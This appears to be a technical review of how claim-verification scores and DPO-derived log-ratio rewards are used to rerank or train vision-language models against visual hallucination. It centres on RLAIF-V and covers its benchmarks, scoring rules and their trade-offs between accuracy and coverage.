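# Claim-Verification Scores as Inference-Time Rewards for Reranking Vision-Language Outputs

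## Visual hallucination, best-of-N selection and preference training

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text and writes text in reply. Its replies often contain hallucinations, which are statements that the image does not support. One family of remedies checks responses automatically. A program splits a response into atomic claims, each a single statement that can be checked on its own. A second model, the labeller, judges whether each claim is true of the image, and its verdicts are combined into a single claim-verification score for the whole response.

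Developers can use that number while the model is answering: they sample several responses and return the one that scores highest. This is best-of-N selection, also known as reranking or rejection sampling. Or they can use the number beforehand, to sort responses into better and worse and train the model on the resulting pairs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, combined preference training on claim checks with best-of-N selection, and their system is the central case here. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, with a V for vision.)

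### How a model samples a response

In the usual design, which Wan, He and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey *Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Foundation Models*, an encoder turns the image into numerical vectors and maps them into the input space of a language model. From there on the system writes as a text-only model does, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and the tokens already written. The software picks a token, appends it and repeats until it picks an end marker. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, a factorisation that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*:

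$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the input (image and prompt together), $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over tokens, which is the form most of the methods below use.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it gives the same response every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so different random seeds can give different responses. Nucleus sampling, a common variant, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, which excludes the least likely tokens.

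The choice of one word can change the rest of a caption. Suppose that after "a woman talking on a cell phone" a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a full stop and 0.4 to the word "while" (the figures are invented). Six in ten samples end there, and the other four have to name something else the woman is doing, whether or not the photograph shows it.

### What counts as a hallucination

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) contains a real counterpart to this example. One captioning system described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a *bench*." The photograph shows the woman and the phone but no bench, so the caption makes one true claim and one false one. Another system wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone, which is correct. CIDEr, a standard metric that compares a caption with human-written ones,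 still gave the caption with the bench a higher score (0.87) than the correct caption (0.54).

The error seems to arise largely because "bench" is a likely word in such a sentence. For another caption, "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork", Rohrbach and colleagues compared the mistaken word "fork" with the predictions of two simpler models. One used only the image and predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The other used only the preceding words, and its first guess for the last word was "fork". The systems they tested that hallucinated more tended to make errors like this one, driven by which words usually go together.

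A measure that counts only hallucinated objects would miss more than half of what annotators corrected in *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier project that shares several authors with RLAIF-V. The annotators corrected false segments in model responses to 1,400 prompts. The responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. Objects made up 41.2% of the corrections, positions 20.3%, numbers 16.5%, attributes such as colour 10.0% and actions 5.3%, with the rest miscellaneous.

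### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection leaves the model's weights alone and samples $N$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to the same input. It then returns

$$\hat{y} = \underset{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; S(x, y)$$

where $S$ is any function that gives a response a number and $\arg\max$ means the response for which that number is largest. If three candidates contain two, zero and one claims that the labeller rejects, and the score is minus the number of rejected claims, the second candidate wins with a score of zero.

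Wan and colleagues describe the method as a form of test-time scaling, which uses more computation on each answer while the weights stay fixed. They compare it with majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer and needs no scoring function. Voting suits questions with short answers, but two paragraph-long descriptions of a photograph will almost never match, so choosing among descriptions requires some kind of score.

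Selection is also limited to responses the model has sampled, so if all $N$ candidates mention the bench, the result will too. It needs responses long enough to differ in interesting ways. Yu and colleagues gave no best-of-N results for RLAIF-V on yes-no and multiple-choice questions because those answers consist of a single token.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Preference training changes the model's weights instead. It uses triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of an input, a preferred response and a less preferred response to the same input ($w$ and $l$ stand for "win" and "lose"). The preferences can come from people. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, collected 10,000 human comparisons for about 3,000 dollars. They told the crowdworkers to choose the response with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only to break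 ties. In RLHF-V, the corrected response was $y_w$ and the original was $y_l$.

For RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt, varying only the random seed. They paired responses with different claim-verification scores, treating the higher-scoring one as the winner. They kept at most two pairs per prompt and discarded some pairs with very short winners until the average lengths of winners and losers differed by less than one word.

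Both responses are sampled from the same model in the same way, so they share a style and differ mainly in content. When the team replaced the preferred responses with human-corrected ones, the share of image descriptions with a hallucinated object after training rose from 10.1% to 25.7%, even though the human text was more accurate. They suspect the model had picked up superficial differences in wording.

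The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name. Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x, y_w, y_l) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big( \beta\, [\, h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l) \,] \big)$$

where $h$ is the log-ratio of a response, the change in its log-probability since training began:

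$$h(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The other symbols are these:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of pairs in it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
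- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the method holds the trained model to the reference; RLAIF-V used 0.1.

Each log-ratio compares how probable a response is now with how probable it was at the start. Before training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred response $e^5$ (about 148) times more probable and the other $e^5$ times less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is then $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, and the loss for that pair falls to about 0.31.

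The gradient raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with the most weight on pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting.

The formula replaces a two-stage procedure. Earlier methods first fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons, assuming that the chance of preferring $y_w$ is $\sigma$ of the difference between the two rewards. They then used reinforcement learning to maximise that reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best solution to that second problem has a known form, and solving it for the reward gives the log-ratios above plus a term that depends only on $x$. The extra term cancels when one subtracts one response's reward from the other's, so the reward model drops out of the calculation. (The log-ratio itself can later serve as a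 score for ranking responses.)

### One set of checks, two uses

Both methods begin with the same steps and part only once every response has its score:

```
image + prompt
   -> the model samples several responses
   -> the labeller checks the claims in each response
   -> each response gets one score
        |
        |-- SELECTION, at generation time
        |     return the highest-scoring response
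        |     (weights unchanged; repeat for every prompt)
        |
        |-- TRAINING, beforehand
              pair a higher-scoring with a lower-scoring response
              -> DPO -> new weights
              -> one response per prompt from then on
```

A developer can use claim checks both to train a model and to rerank its responses. RLAIF-V used them for training, but at generation time Yu and colleagues ranked responses by the trained model's own probabilities, without checking any new claims.

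### The benchmarks

Most comparisons of the two methods rely on a handful of tests. Several of these tests use COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled 80 types of everyday object. GPT-4V, a vision model that OpenAI released in 2023, serves as a yardstick.

| Measure | What it counts | Items | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | Share of mentioned objects that are not in the image (CHAIRi); share of captions with at least one such object (CHAIRs) | No fixed set; 500 COCO images in a common set-up | Rule |
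| Object HalBench | The same two shares, as mention-level and response-level hallucination rates | 300 COCO images, 8 prompt wordings | ChatGPT lists the objects; a rule compares them with the labels |
| AMBER, generative part | Hallucinated objects (CHAIR), responses containing any (Hal), coverage (Cover), and objects that people would also tend to imagine (Cog) | 1,004 images, one prompt each | Rule |
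| AMBER, yes-no part | Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 on existence, attributes and relations | 14,216 questions | Rule |
| MMHal-Bench | Quality score; share of responses with a hallucination | 96 image-question pairs | GPT-4, from text only; people in some studies |
| MHumanEval | Share of responses with a hallucination | 146 image-question pairs | People |
| RefoMB | Share of comparisons won against GPT-4V, on trustworthiness and overall | 360 instructions on 120 images | GPT-4, from a long written description |

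CHAIR is the oldest of these metrics. Rohrbach and colleagues used a list of synonyms to match the words of a caption to COCO's object types, then looked for each object in the image's labels and human-written captions. The bench caption mentions three objects, one of which is not in the image, so its CHAIRi is 0.33 and its CHAIRs is 1.

The CHAIR metric is still used, but on much longer texts. In 2018 the captions were single sentences, and between 7.4% and 17.7% of them contained a hallucinated object. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies the same formulas to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, and *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses the same limit for descriptions of 500 random COCO images. A long description has many more chances to include a hallucinated object, so CHAIRs figures from different set-ups are not comparable.

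Object HalBench is essentially CHAIR with ChatGPT extracting the objects. Yu and colleagues made this change for RLHF-V because they found ChatGPT more accurate than exact word matching. In *AMBER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept to a rule-based method to avoid the cost of a language-model judge, and widened the vocabulary to 337 object types. They acknowledge that their software may mistake the colour "orange" for a fruit, or count the "water" in "water bottle" as a hallucinated object.

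The judge is the least reliable part of benchmarks that go beyond fixed lists of objects. Sun and colleagues wrote the MMHal-Bench questions to make one model, a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, hallucinate. Their GPT-4 judge could not take images, so they gave it object names and a human-written answer. It agreed with people in 94% of cases on whether a response contained a hallucination. The RLHF-V team found the same judge unreliable because the text annotations were incomplete, so they used human raters to measure the hallucination rate. They also built MHumanEval, which takes 50 samples from Object HalBench and all 96 from MMHal-Bench and has people mark the false segments.

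The RLAIF-V team built RefoMB to address this problem. It gives GPT-4 a description of each image, averaging 706 words, that people have corrected and extended. In samples of 100 comparisons from each benchmark, a human annotator agreed with the benchmark's verdict 96 times for RefoMB and 85 times for MMHal-Bench. The 85 is for judging which of two responses is better, whereas Sun's 94% is for judging whether a single response hallucinates.

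The small tests are also coarse. On MMHal-Bench one response is worth about one percentage point, so a four-point improvement amounts to four responses.

### Why a hallucination rate needs a coverage figure

A model can lower its hallucination rate by naming only the one or two most obvious objects, and an empty answer contains no hallucinations at all. Coverage, also called object recall, guards against this by measuring how much of the image's content the response mentions. AMBER's version, Cover, is the fraction of the image's annotated objects that the response mentions.

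Wang and colleagues cut responses off at different lengths and found that coverage and the share of responses with a hallucination tended to rise together as the text grew longer. Comparing models on that share alone can mislead. GPT-4V hallucinated in more of its descriptions than the open model Qwen-VL (30.7% against 23.6%), but it also mentioned more of the annotated objects (67.1% against 49.4%), and a slightly smaller share of the objects it mentioned were false (4.6% against 5.5%).

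How much coverage to give up for accuracy depends partly on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of visually impaired people who used automatic captions, some of whom cared more about correctness and others about completeness.

Some recent work reports coverage as well as hallucination. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) gives all four of AMBER's generative measures, and *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) adds recall to CHAIR to account for coverage. Other benchmarks do less to penalize responses that say little. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive responses can score well on MMHal-Bench. Object HalBench excludes responses that mention no COCO object from its response-level rate, so they don't improve the score, but a response that names one obvious object correctly still counts as free of hallucination. RLAIF-V's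 evaluation used Object HalBench and only the yes-no part of AMBER, neither of which measures coverage.

The gap matters particularly for best-of-N selection. If a score only subtracts points for false claims, a response that makes no claims gets the maximum score. With many candidates, selection is more likely to return a very short response.

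## Scoring a whole response from checks on its claims

Yu and colleagues use RLAIF-V's claim-verification score to label training data and do not run it at inference. Their experiments therefore show how well the score works for building training pairs. The evidence on reranking with claim checks comes from other work.

### From a response to a number

The procedure has three stages, which Yu and colleagues call divide, conquer and combine. In the divide stage, a language model takes the question and the response and rewrites the response's facts as self-contained sentences, leaving out subjective statements. The team fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model to do this, using examples from a larger one.

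The same small model then turns each claim into a yes-no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" The model's instructions are to add no content and to keep any negation, because losing a "not" would reverse the meaning of the answer. The labeller receives the image and one question at a time. The program reads the labeller's probability $p_{\mathrm{yes}}$ of answering "Yes" or "yes" and its probability $p_{\mathrm{no}}$ of answering "No" or "no".

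For a response with claims $c_1, \dots, c_m$, combining the verdicts means counting the claims for which "no" is the more probable answer:

$$n_{\mathrm{rej}} = \#\{\, i : p_{\mathrm{no}}(c_i) > p_{\mathrm{yes}}(c_i) \,\}, \qquad S = -n_{\mathrm{rej}}$$

If the splitter divides the caption about the woman on the bench into "The woman is talking on a cell phone" and "The woman is sitting on a bench", a correct labeller rejects the second claim and the score is −1. If the splitter also produces "There is a bench", the same mistake lowers the score by two points. A false object that the response describes at length will usually lower the score more than one it mentions in passing.

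The labeller can be a larger model than the one it checks, or the same model. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT checked the responses of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, while the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM checked its own.

### What the checks miss

Subjective filler does not affect the score under this scheme, because the splitter removes it before checking. Hedged statements are harder to handle, because it is difficult to answer no to a question like "Is there possibly a dog?" The splitting prompt in *IntroConformal* (2026) also drops remarks such as "a serene backdrop", but it restates hedged claims as plain assertions, so "possibly a dog" is checked as "there is a dog".

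Splitting can also destroy a relation between two facts. Suppose a photograph shows one man with an umbrella and another in a hat. "The man with the umbrella is wearing a hat" is false, but a careless splitter could turn it into "A man has an umbrella" and "A man is wearing a hat", which are both true. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026), a method for deciding whether an image supports a statement, therefore collects judgements on both the whole statement and its separate facts. A learned selector then chooses the final label.

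The labeller also makes mistakes. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) had models answer yes-no questions about claims from their own descriptions, and checked 100 answers per model by hand. LLaVA 1.5's "yes" answers were right 97% of the time about whether an object was present, 82% of the time about attributes and 74% of the time about relations. Its "no" answers were right 94%, 80% and 77% of the time, so nearly a quarter of the relations it rejected were true.

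Han and colleagues then built preference pairs from such answers. For image descriptions, they got the best results by checking only whether objects existed. When they also checked attributes and relations, the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination after training rose from 12.5% to 15.2%. But that measure covers only objects, so it would miss any improvement in attributes or relations. AMBER's yes-no questions cover both, and the F1 score on them barely changed (83.3 against 83.2).

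A different checker may help. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model answering questions about an image may also hallucinate, and that repeated questioning can carry its bias forward. The method instead gives a detector several equivalent queries about an object and checks whether the detector's scores and marked regions agree. This works for claims about objects, which were already the easiest to check.

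### Separate claims or one overall grade

Asking the labeller to grade the whole response would be simpler. Yu and colleagues tried this with a long prompt that listed several criteria, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. They compared it with claim checks by the same labeller, claim checks by the smaller OmniLMM, and VL-Feedback, an existing dataset of GPT-4V judgements. In each case they trained LLaVA 1.5 on the resulting pairs. Before training, 54.5% of the model's Object HalBench descriptions contained a hallucinated object.

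| Source of the pairs | Human agreement with the pairs | Descriptions with a hallucinated object after training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade, 34B labeller | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Claim checks, 34B labeller | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| Claim checks, 12B labeller | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V judgements (VL-Feedback) | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Training on the pairs from overall grades barely improved the model. The smaller labeller did far better with separate claims than the larger one did with a single grade, which suggests that splitting responses into claims mattered more than the labeller's size.

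The agreement figures count ties as agreement, because a pair was correct if people thought the preferred response was at least as good as the other. Random pairs would therefore score above 50%. The samples may also have been small, since 96.7% and 66.7% match 29 and 20 pairs out of 30. The gap in hallucination after training is stronger evidence than these figures.

Training a model specifically to judge responses can produce a better overall grade. *VL-GENRM* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) does this and uses the model's probability of answering "Yes", meaning the response is correct, as the score. An object detector helps build the training data, but the finished judge gives one probability for the whole response. Two responses almost never get the same score, but the score doesn't show which statement in a long description is wrong.

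### Counting rejected claims or taking their proportion

Once the labeller has checked the claims, there are several ways to add up the verdicts, and they can disagree about which response is best. Consider three invented candidates for the same prompt:

| Candidate | Claims | Rejected | Accepted | RLAIF-V score | Proportion rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 10 | −2 | 16.7% |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | **−1** | 25.0% |
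| C | 20 | 3 | **17** | −3 | **15.0%** |

If the response with the fewest rejected claims ranks first, B wins, even though a quarter of its claims are false. C wins if the score is the proportion of claims rejected or the number accepted. A reader who wants as few false statements as possible should get B, but someone who cannot see the photograph and wants to know what is in it might prefer C.

For training, counting worked better than using proportions. When Yu and colleagues compared the two directly, people agreed with 96.7% of the pairs from counts and 83.3% of those from proportions. After training with counts, 13.3% of Object HalBench descriptions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 27.1% after training with proportions. On MHumanEval, human raters found hallucinations in 41.8% of responses with counts and 53.4% with proportions.

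Han and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a separate test, though the difference was smaller. After training on counts, 12.5% of AMBER descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 14.6% after training on proportions. They argue that every false claim matters equally, and that dividing by the number of claims makes each error count for less in a long response.

If B were padded with four safe claims, such as that the room has a floor, its proportion of rejected claims would fall to 12.5% and it would beat C, even though it would still contain the false claim.

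We can't tell from these results which rule is better for reranking. Both teams judged the trained models mainly by their error rates, which suits a score that counts errors. RLAIF-V also balanced the lengths of its training pairs, so the count was less likely to favour short responses.

One can put the choice in a single formula by giving a point for each accepted claim and taking away $\lambda$ points for each rejected one:

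$$S_\lambda = n_{\mathrm{acc}} - \lambda\, n_{\mathrm{rej}}$$

Candidate A then scores $10 - 2\lambda$, B scores $3 - \lambda$ and C scores $17 - 3\lambda$. With these numbers, C wins when $\lambda$ is below 7, B wins when it is above 7, and all three tie at 7. RLAIF-V's rule is the extreme case in which no number of true claims can make up for a false one. That rule may be right for a medical report but too strict for a description of a holiday photograph.

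The formula still weights all errors equally, so a slightly wrong shade of blue lowers the score as much as an invented person. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) uses a detector that assigns each hallucination a type and a severity, with three points for a major one. Under such a scheme, B could rank below C if B's one error were serious and C's three were trivial.

### Short responses and tied scores

Counting rejected claims favours short responses even when they are no more accurate. If the labeller rejects each claim independently with a probability of 15%, a response with 4 claims has a 52% chance of a perfect score ($0.85^4$). The chance falls to 14% with 12 claims and 4% with 20.

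The labeller's mistakes add to the effect. If it wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a fully correct response with 20 claims loses one point on average, while one with 4 claims loses 0.2.

In training, Yu and colleagues could filter pairs by length, and it did no harm if a prompt lost all its pairs. But a reranker has to return a response for every prompt. It could require a minimum number of claims, though the right minimum depends on the question. One claim is enough for "What colour is the bus?" but not for "Describe this street."

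Ties are a similar problem. The scores are whole numbers and often small, so several of 16 candidates may have no rejected claims. Both teams could leave ties out of their training pairs, but a reranker needs a rule for breaking them. Choosing at random wastes some of the benefit of sampling several candidates. The reranker could instead choose the tied candidate with the most accepted claims, which would favour fuller answers without allowing more rejected claims, but would also reward padding.

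Another option is to keep the labeller's probabilities instead of reducing them to yes or no. RLAIF-V's rule accepts a claim with a 51% chance of being true and one with a 99% chance alike. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scores, repeated evaluations and separate criteria all make a model a better verifier, and that better verification improves best-of-N selection on long tasks.

But finer scores help only if they separate the candidates. Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, combined pass-or-fail checks with graded scores on code, robot plans and questions about documents. The gains came from using the pass-or-fail checks to compare candidates. Among the candidates that passed, the graded scores were so close that changing their weights rarely changed the winner. A model that chose the weights for each task did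 no better than equal weights.

Their strict checks remove a candidate outright, which makes sense for code that does not compile. This would be too harsh for image descriptions, because excluding every response with a rejected claim would eliminate A, B and C.

### Adding coverage to the score

*A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) gives the example of the caption "a cat sitting on a table near a lamp", which is accurate but leaves out the cat's markings, a spiral-bound notebook and the grain of the wood. If the labeller accepts every claim in the caption, a fuller description can at best tie with it on the number of rejected claims.

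Han and colleagues tested a simple correction while building their training pairs. They kept a pair only if the preferred response had at least as many claims as the other one. (All three possible pairs among A, B and C would fail, because the candidate with fewer rejected claims is always the shorter one.) The rule removed 53% of the pairs and changed the trained model considerably:

| LLaVA 1.5 on AMBER | Coverage | Descriptions with a hallucination | F1 on yes-no questions |
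|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.0% | 36.4% | 74.7 |
| Trained on counts of rejected claims | 50.2% | 10.3% | 85.2 |
| Trained with the coverage rule as well | 57.8% | 25.9% | 80.4 |

Coverage rose by 7.6 points, but the hallucination rate rose by 15.6. Han and colleagues thought the gain in coverage didn't justify the added hallucination and dropped the rule. The model trained with the rule still beat the original model on all three measures, and some of the added hallucination may come from training on less than half as many pairs. Because the rule changed the training data, this result is only indirect evidence of what a coverage rule would do in reranking.

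The rise in hallucination is a little surprising, because the preferred response in every pair that passes the rule has fewer rejected claims and more accepted ones. Hallucination probably rose because the model learned to write more, which gave it more opportunities to be wrong.

Recent captioning work includes coverage in the training reward. *BalCapRL* (2026) splits both the model's caption and a reference caption into claims. It rewards precision, the share of the model's claims that are correct, and recall, the share of the reference's claims that the model's caption covers. *CCCaption* (2026) uses two similar scores, called correctness and completeness.

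A reward for coverage has the opposite flaw, since a model can raise it by writing more. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) therefore gives each image a length budget. *CineCap* (2026), which trains a model to describe camera work in videos, applies the coverage reward only if a caption is accurate enough. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives no credit for unsupported claims and limits the credit for true details that the reference caption lacks.

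A reranker cannot use these rewards directly, because a user's new photograph has no reference caption. It also cannot measure coverage against everything in the image, since, as *VCap* (2026) points out, no one can list every fact an image contains. It can count accepted claims. It could also compare the candidates. If the labeller accepts one description's claim that there is a notebook, the descriptions that don't mention it have probably missed it.

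### Reranking with checked claims

Two methods from 2026 check visual claims at inference. Both work on questions with a correct answer, so they measure accuracy rather than the faithfulness or coverage of a description.

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, rerank step-by-step solutions to problems that involve diagrams, tables and other images. Many systems for this task use a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution. One such model gave a good rating to a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that did not exist in the figure. The team's method, explicit visual premise verification or EVPV, checks the visual facts behind the steps:

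1. The model being reranked samples eight solutions. Beside each step it writes the visual fact that the step depends on, such as "the radius is 2", or marks the step as not depending on the image.
2. A separate model extracts a list of facts from the image, each with a confidence. It does this once per question and reuses the list for all eight solutions.
3. A program compares each stated premise $j$ with the list and gives it a support score $p_j$ between 0 and 1. A premise with no match gets 0, and one that the program cannot interpret gets 0.5.
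4. The program combines the support scores into one reliability value for the solution and uses it to scale the ratings of the steps that depend on the image.
5. It combines the step ratings into a score for each solution and returns the solution with the highest score.

The reliability $r$ of a solution with $M$ premises is a geometric mean, and the gate $\alpha$ is the factor that multiplies the ratings of its visual steps:

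$$r = \Big( \prod_{j=1}^{M} (p_j + \epsilon) \Big)^{1/M}, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\big(10\,(r - 0.5)\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is one millionth, which keeps a single zero from making the whole product zero. Four premises with a support of 0.9 each give $r = 0.9$ and a gate of 0.98, so the ratings hardly change. If one of the four has no support, $r$ falls to about 0.03 and the gate to about 0.01, so the visual steps count as neither good nor bad. With one unsupported premise among twenty, the gate is still about 0.39, so an unsupported premise lowers the gate less in a long solution, as it would if the rule used a proportion.

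Step ratings run from −1 to 1, and the gate moves them towards zero. When the premises are unreliable, a visual step rated 0.8 loses nearly all its credit, and one rated −0.8 loses nearly all its penalty. The gate can therefore raise the score of a solution with invented premises if the step verifier rated its visual steps negatively.

The team tested the method on six benchmarks with three sizes of the InternVL2.5 model. The table gives average accuracy and includes VisualPRM, an earlier process reward model that does not check premises separately:

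| Model being reranked | One sample | Best of 8, VisualPRM | Best of 8, EVPV | EVPV's gain over one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 8B | 32.84% | 41.40% | 41.67% | 8.83 points |
| InternVL2.5 26B | 37.23% | 45.80% | 46.75% | 9.52 points |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 45.44% | 50.70% | 55.22% | 9.78 points |

At the two smaller sizes, most of the gain comes from reranking itself, since VisualPRM achieves nearly as much. EVPV's advantage over VisualPRM is 0.27 points at 8B, 0.95 at 26B and 4.52 at 38B. On two of the six benchmarks, MathVision and MathVerse-VO, VisualPRM did better at both smaller sizes. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the premise check, because Wang and colleagues trained their own step verifier too.

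The ablations come closer to isolating the value of the extracted facts, but they measure how well the system judges single steps, not how well it reranks. Macro-F1 (the average of F1 over the correct and incorrect classes) fell from 67.46 to 62.11 without the facts and to 59.82 with the facts shuffled. Much of this benefit may come from giving the step verifier better information, because the verifier apparently reads the facts too, and multiplying a rating by a positive gate cannot turn a good rating into a bad one.

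The method also depends on both lists being right. When people checked the extracted facts for 534 questions, 82% of the facts were correct and the list included 92% of those needed. Relations were again the weak point, with 74% correct. The InternVL models failed to declare a premise for 5.9% of the steps that needed one (10.6% for the 8B model and 1.2% for the 38B model). This difference may help explain why the larger model gained more.

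The rule for combining the ratings mattered less than it did in RLAIF-V. The 8B model's accuracy stayed between 39.5% and 41.7% across five rules, including the plain share of steps rated correct. A solution has to end in an answer, so leaving things out is a less useful way to get a high score.

*Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) checks the claims in candidate answers without asking the evaluated model to list its premises. Qwen3-VL-30B sampled 16 answers to each question in four medical image datasets, and the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B served as the judge. A program merges equivalent claims from different answers and records whether each answer asserts, denies or does not address each claim. One check can then raise the scores of some answers and lower those of others, and the judge doesn't have to check the same claim again for each answer.

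The ranking starts from a majority vote. The program has limited resources for checking, so it runs the checks most likely to change the winner relative to the resources they use. It also weights each kind of check by how well that kind separates good candidates from bad ones, whereas RLAIF-V gives every verdict the same weight. A kind of check that does no better than chance has no effect on the ranking.

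The method improved selection in some cases but not all, and it answered some questions correctly that the majority vote had got wrong. It can help only if the judge is reliable and the leading candidates disagree on the claim being checked, because a verdict that changes all their scores equally does not change which one is chosen.

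## Using the aligned model's own probabilities as the score

In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues rank candidates by how much more probable preference training has made them, without checking any claims. They call this method self-feedback guidance.

The trained model generates several responses with nucleus sampling. Yu and colleagues drew 32 from their 7-billion-parameter model and, to limit computation, 16 from their 12-billion-parameter one. The method then takes the log of the ratio between each response's probability under the trained model and under the starting model, divides it by the number of tokens, and returns the highest-scoring response. This lowered most of the hallucination rates they measured on these two models.

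### Why the log-ratio acts as a reward

The justification comes from the reinforcement-learning problem that DPO replaces. As Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, set it out, the aim is to find the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[ r(x,y) \big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big( \pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \big)$$

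where $r$ is the reward and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over responses sampled from $\pi$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$. It measures how far the distribution $p$ is from $q$, and it is zero only when the two are the same.

Now define a new distribution by multiplying the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward:

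$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The sum $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big( \pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x) \big)$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best model is therefore $\pi^*$, and solving its definition for the reward gives

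$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

*GIFT* (2025) describes $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, as intractable. Best-of-N selection doesn't need it because, as *Reward Auditor* (2025) notes, $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. It therefore cancels when candidates for the same prompt are compared, just as it does in the DPO loss.

Because the score omits the $Z(x)$ term, which varies between prompts, scores for different photographs are not comparable, and no fixed threshold can show that all the candidates for a photograph are bad. A count of rejected claims does not have this limitation, because a response with five rejected claims is suspect on any photograph.

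Conversely, any fine-tuned model $\pi_\theta$, however it was trained, is the exact solution of this problem for the reward $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, since $Z(x)$ is then 1. Whether that reward is related to hallucination depends on the training data.

### How the claim verdicts reach the score

In RLAIF-V, the labeller's verdicts affect the score only through the preference pairs used in training. For a new photograph, the log-ratio in effect predicts which candidate would have fewer rejected claims.

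DPO uses only the order of the two responses in a pair, so a pair with zero and one rejected claims counts the same in training as a pair with zero and five. If the labeller regularly rejects a certain kind of true statement, training can build that mistake into the score, which comes with no verdicts that someone could check. Like an overall grade, the score rarely produces ties but doesn't show which claim lowered it.

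Yu and colleagues trained each model in four rounds, sampling new responses and building new pairs at the start of each round. They describe $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the base reference policy. If that is the model before the first round, the log-ratio adds up the changes from all four rounds, because the probabilities under the intermediate models cancel.

### Why the sum can favour short answers

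A response's probability is a product over its tokens, so the reward (without the $Z(x)$ term) is a sum:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A token adds a positive term to the score if training made it more likely in its context and a negative term if training made it less likely. When most terms are slightly negative, extra tokens usually lower the total, so short responses tend to score higher.

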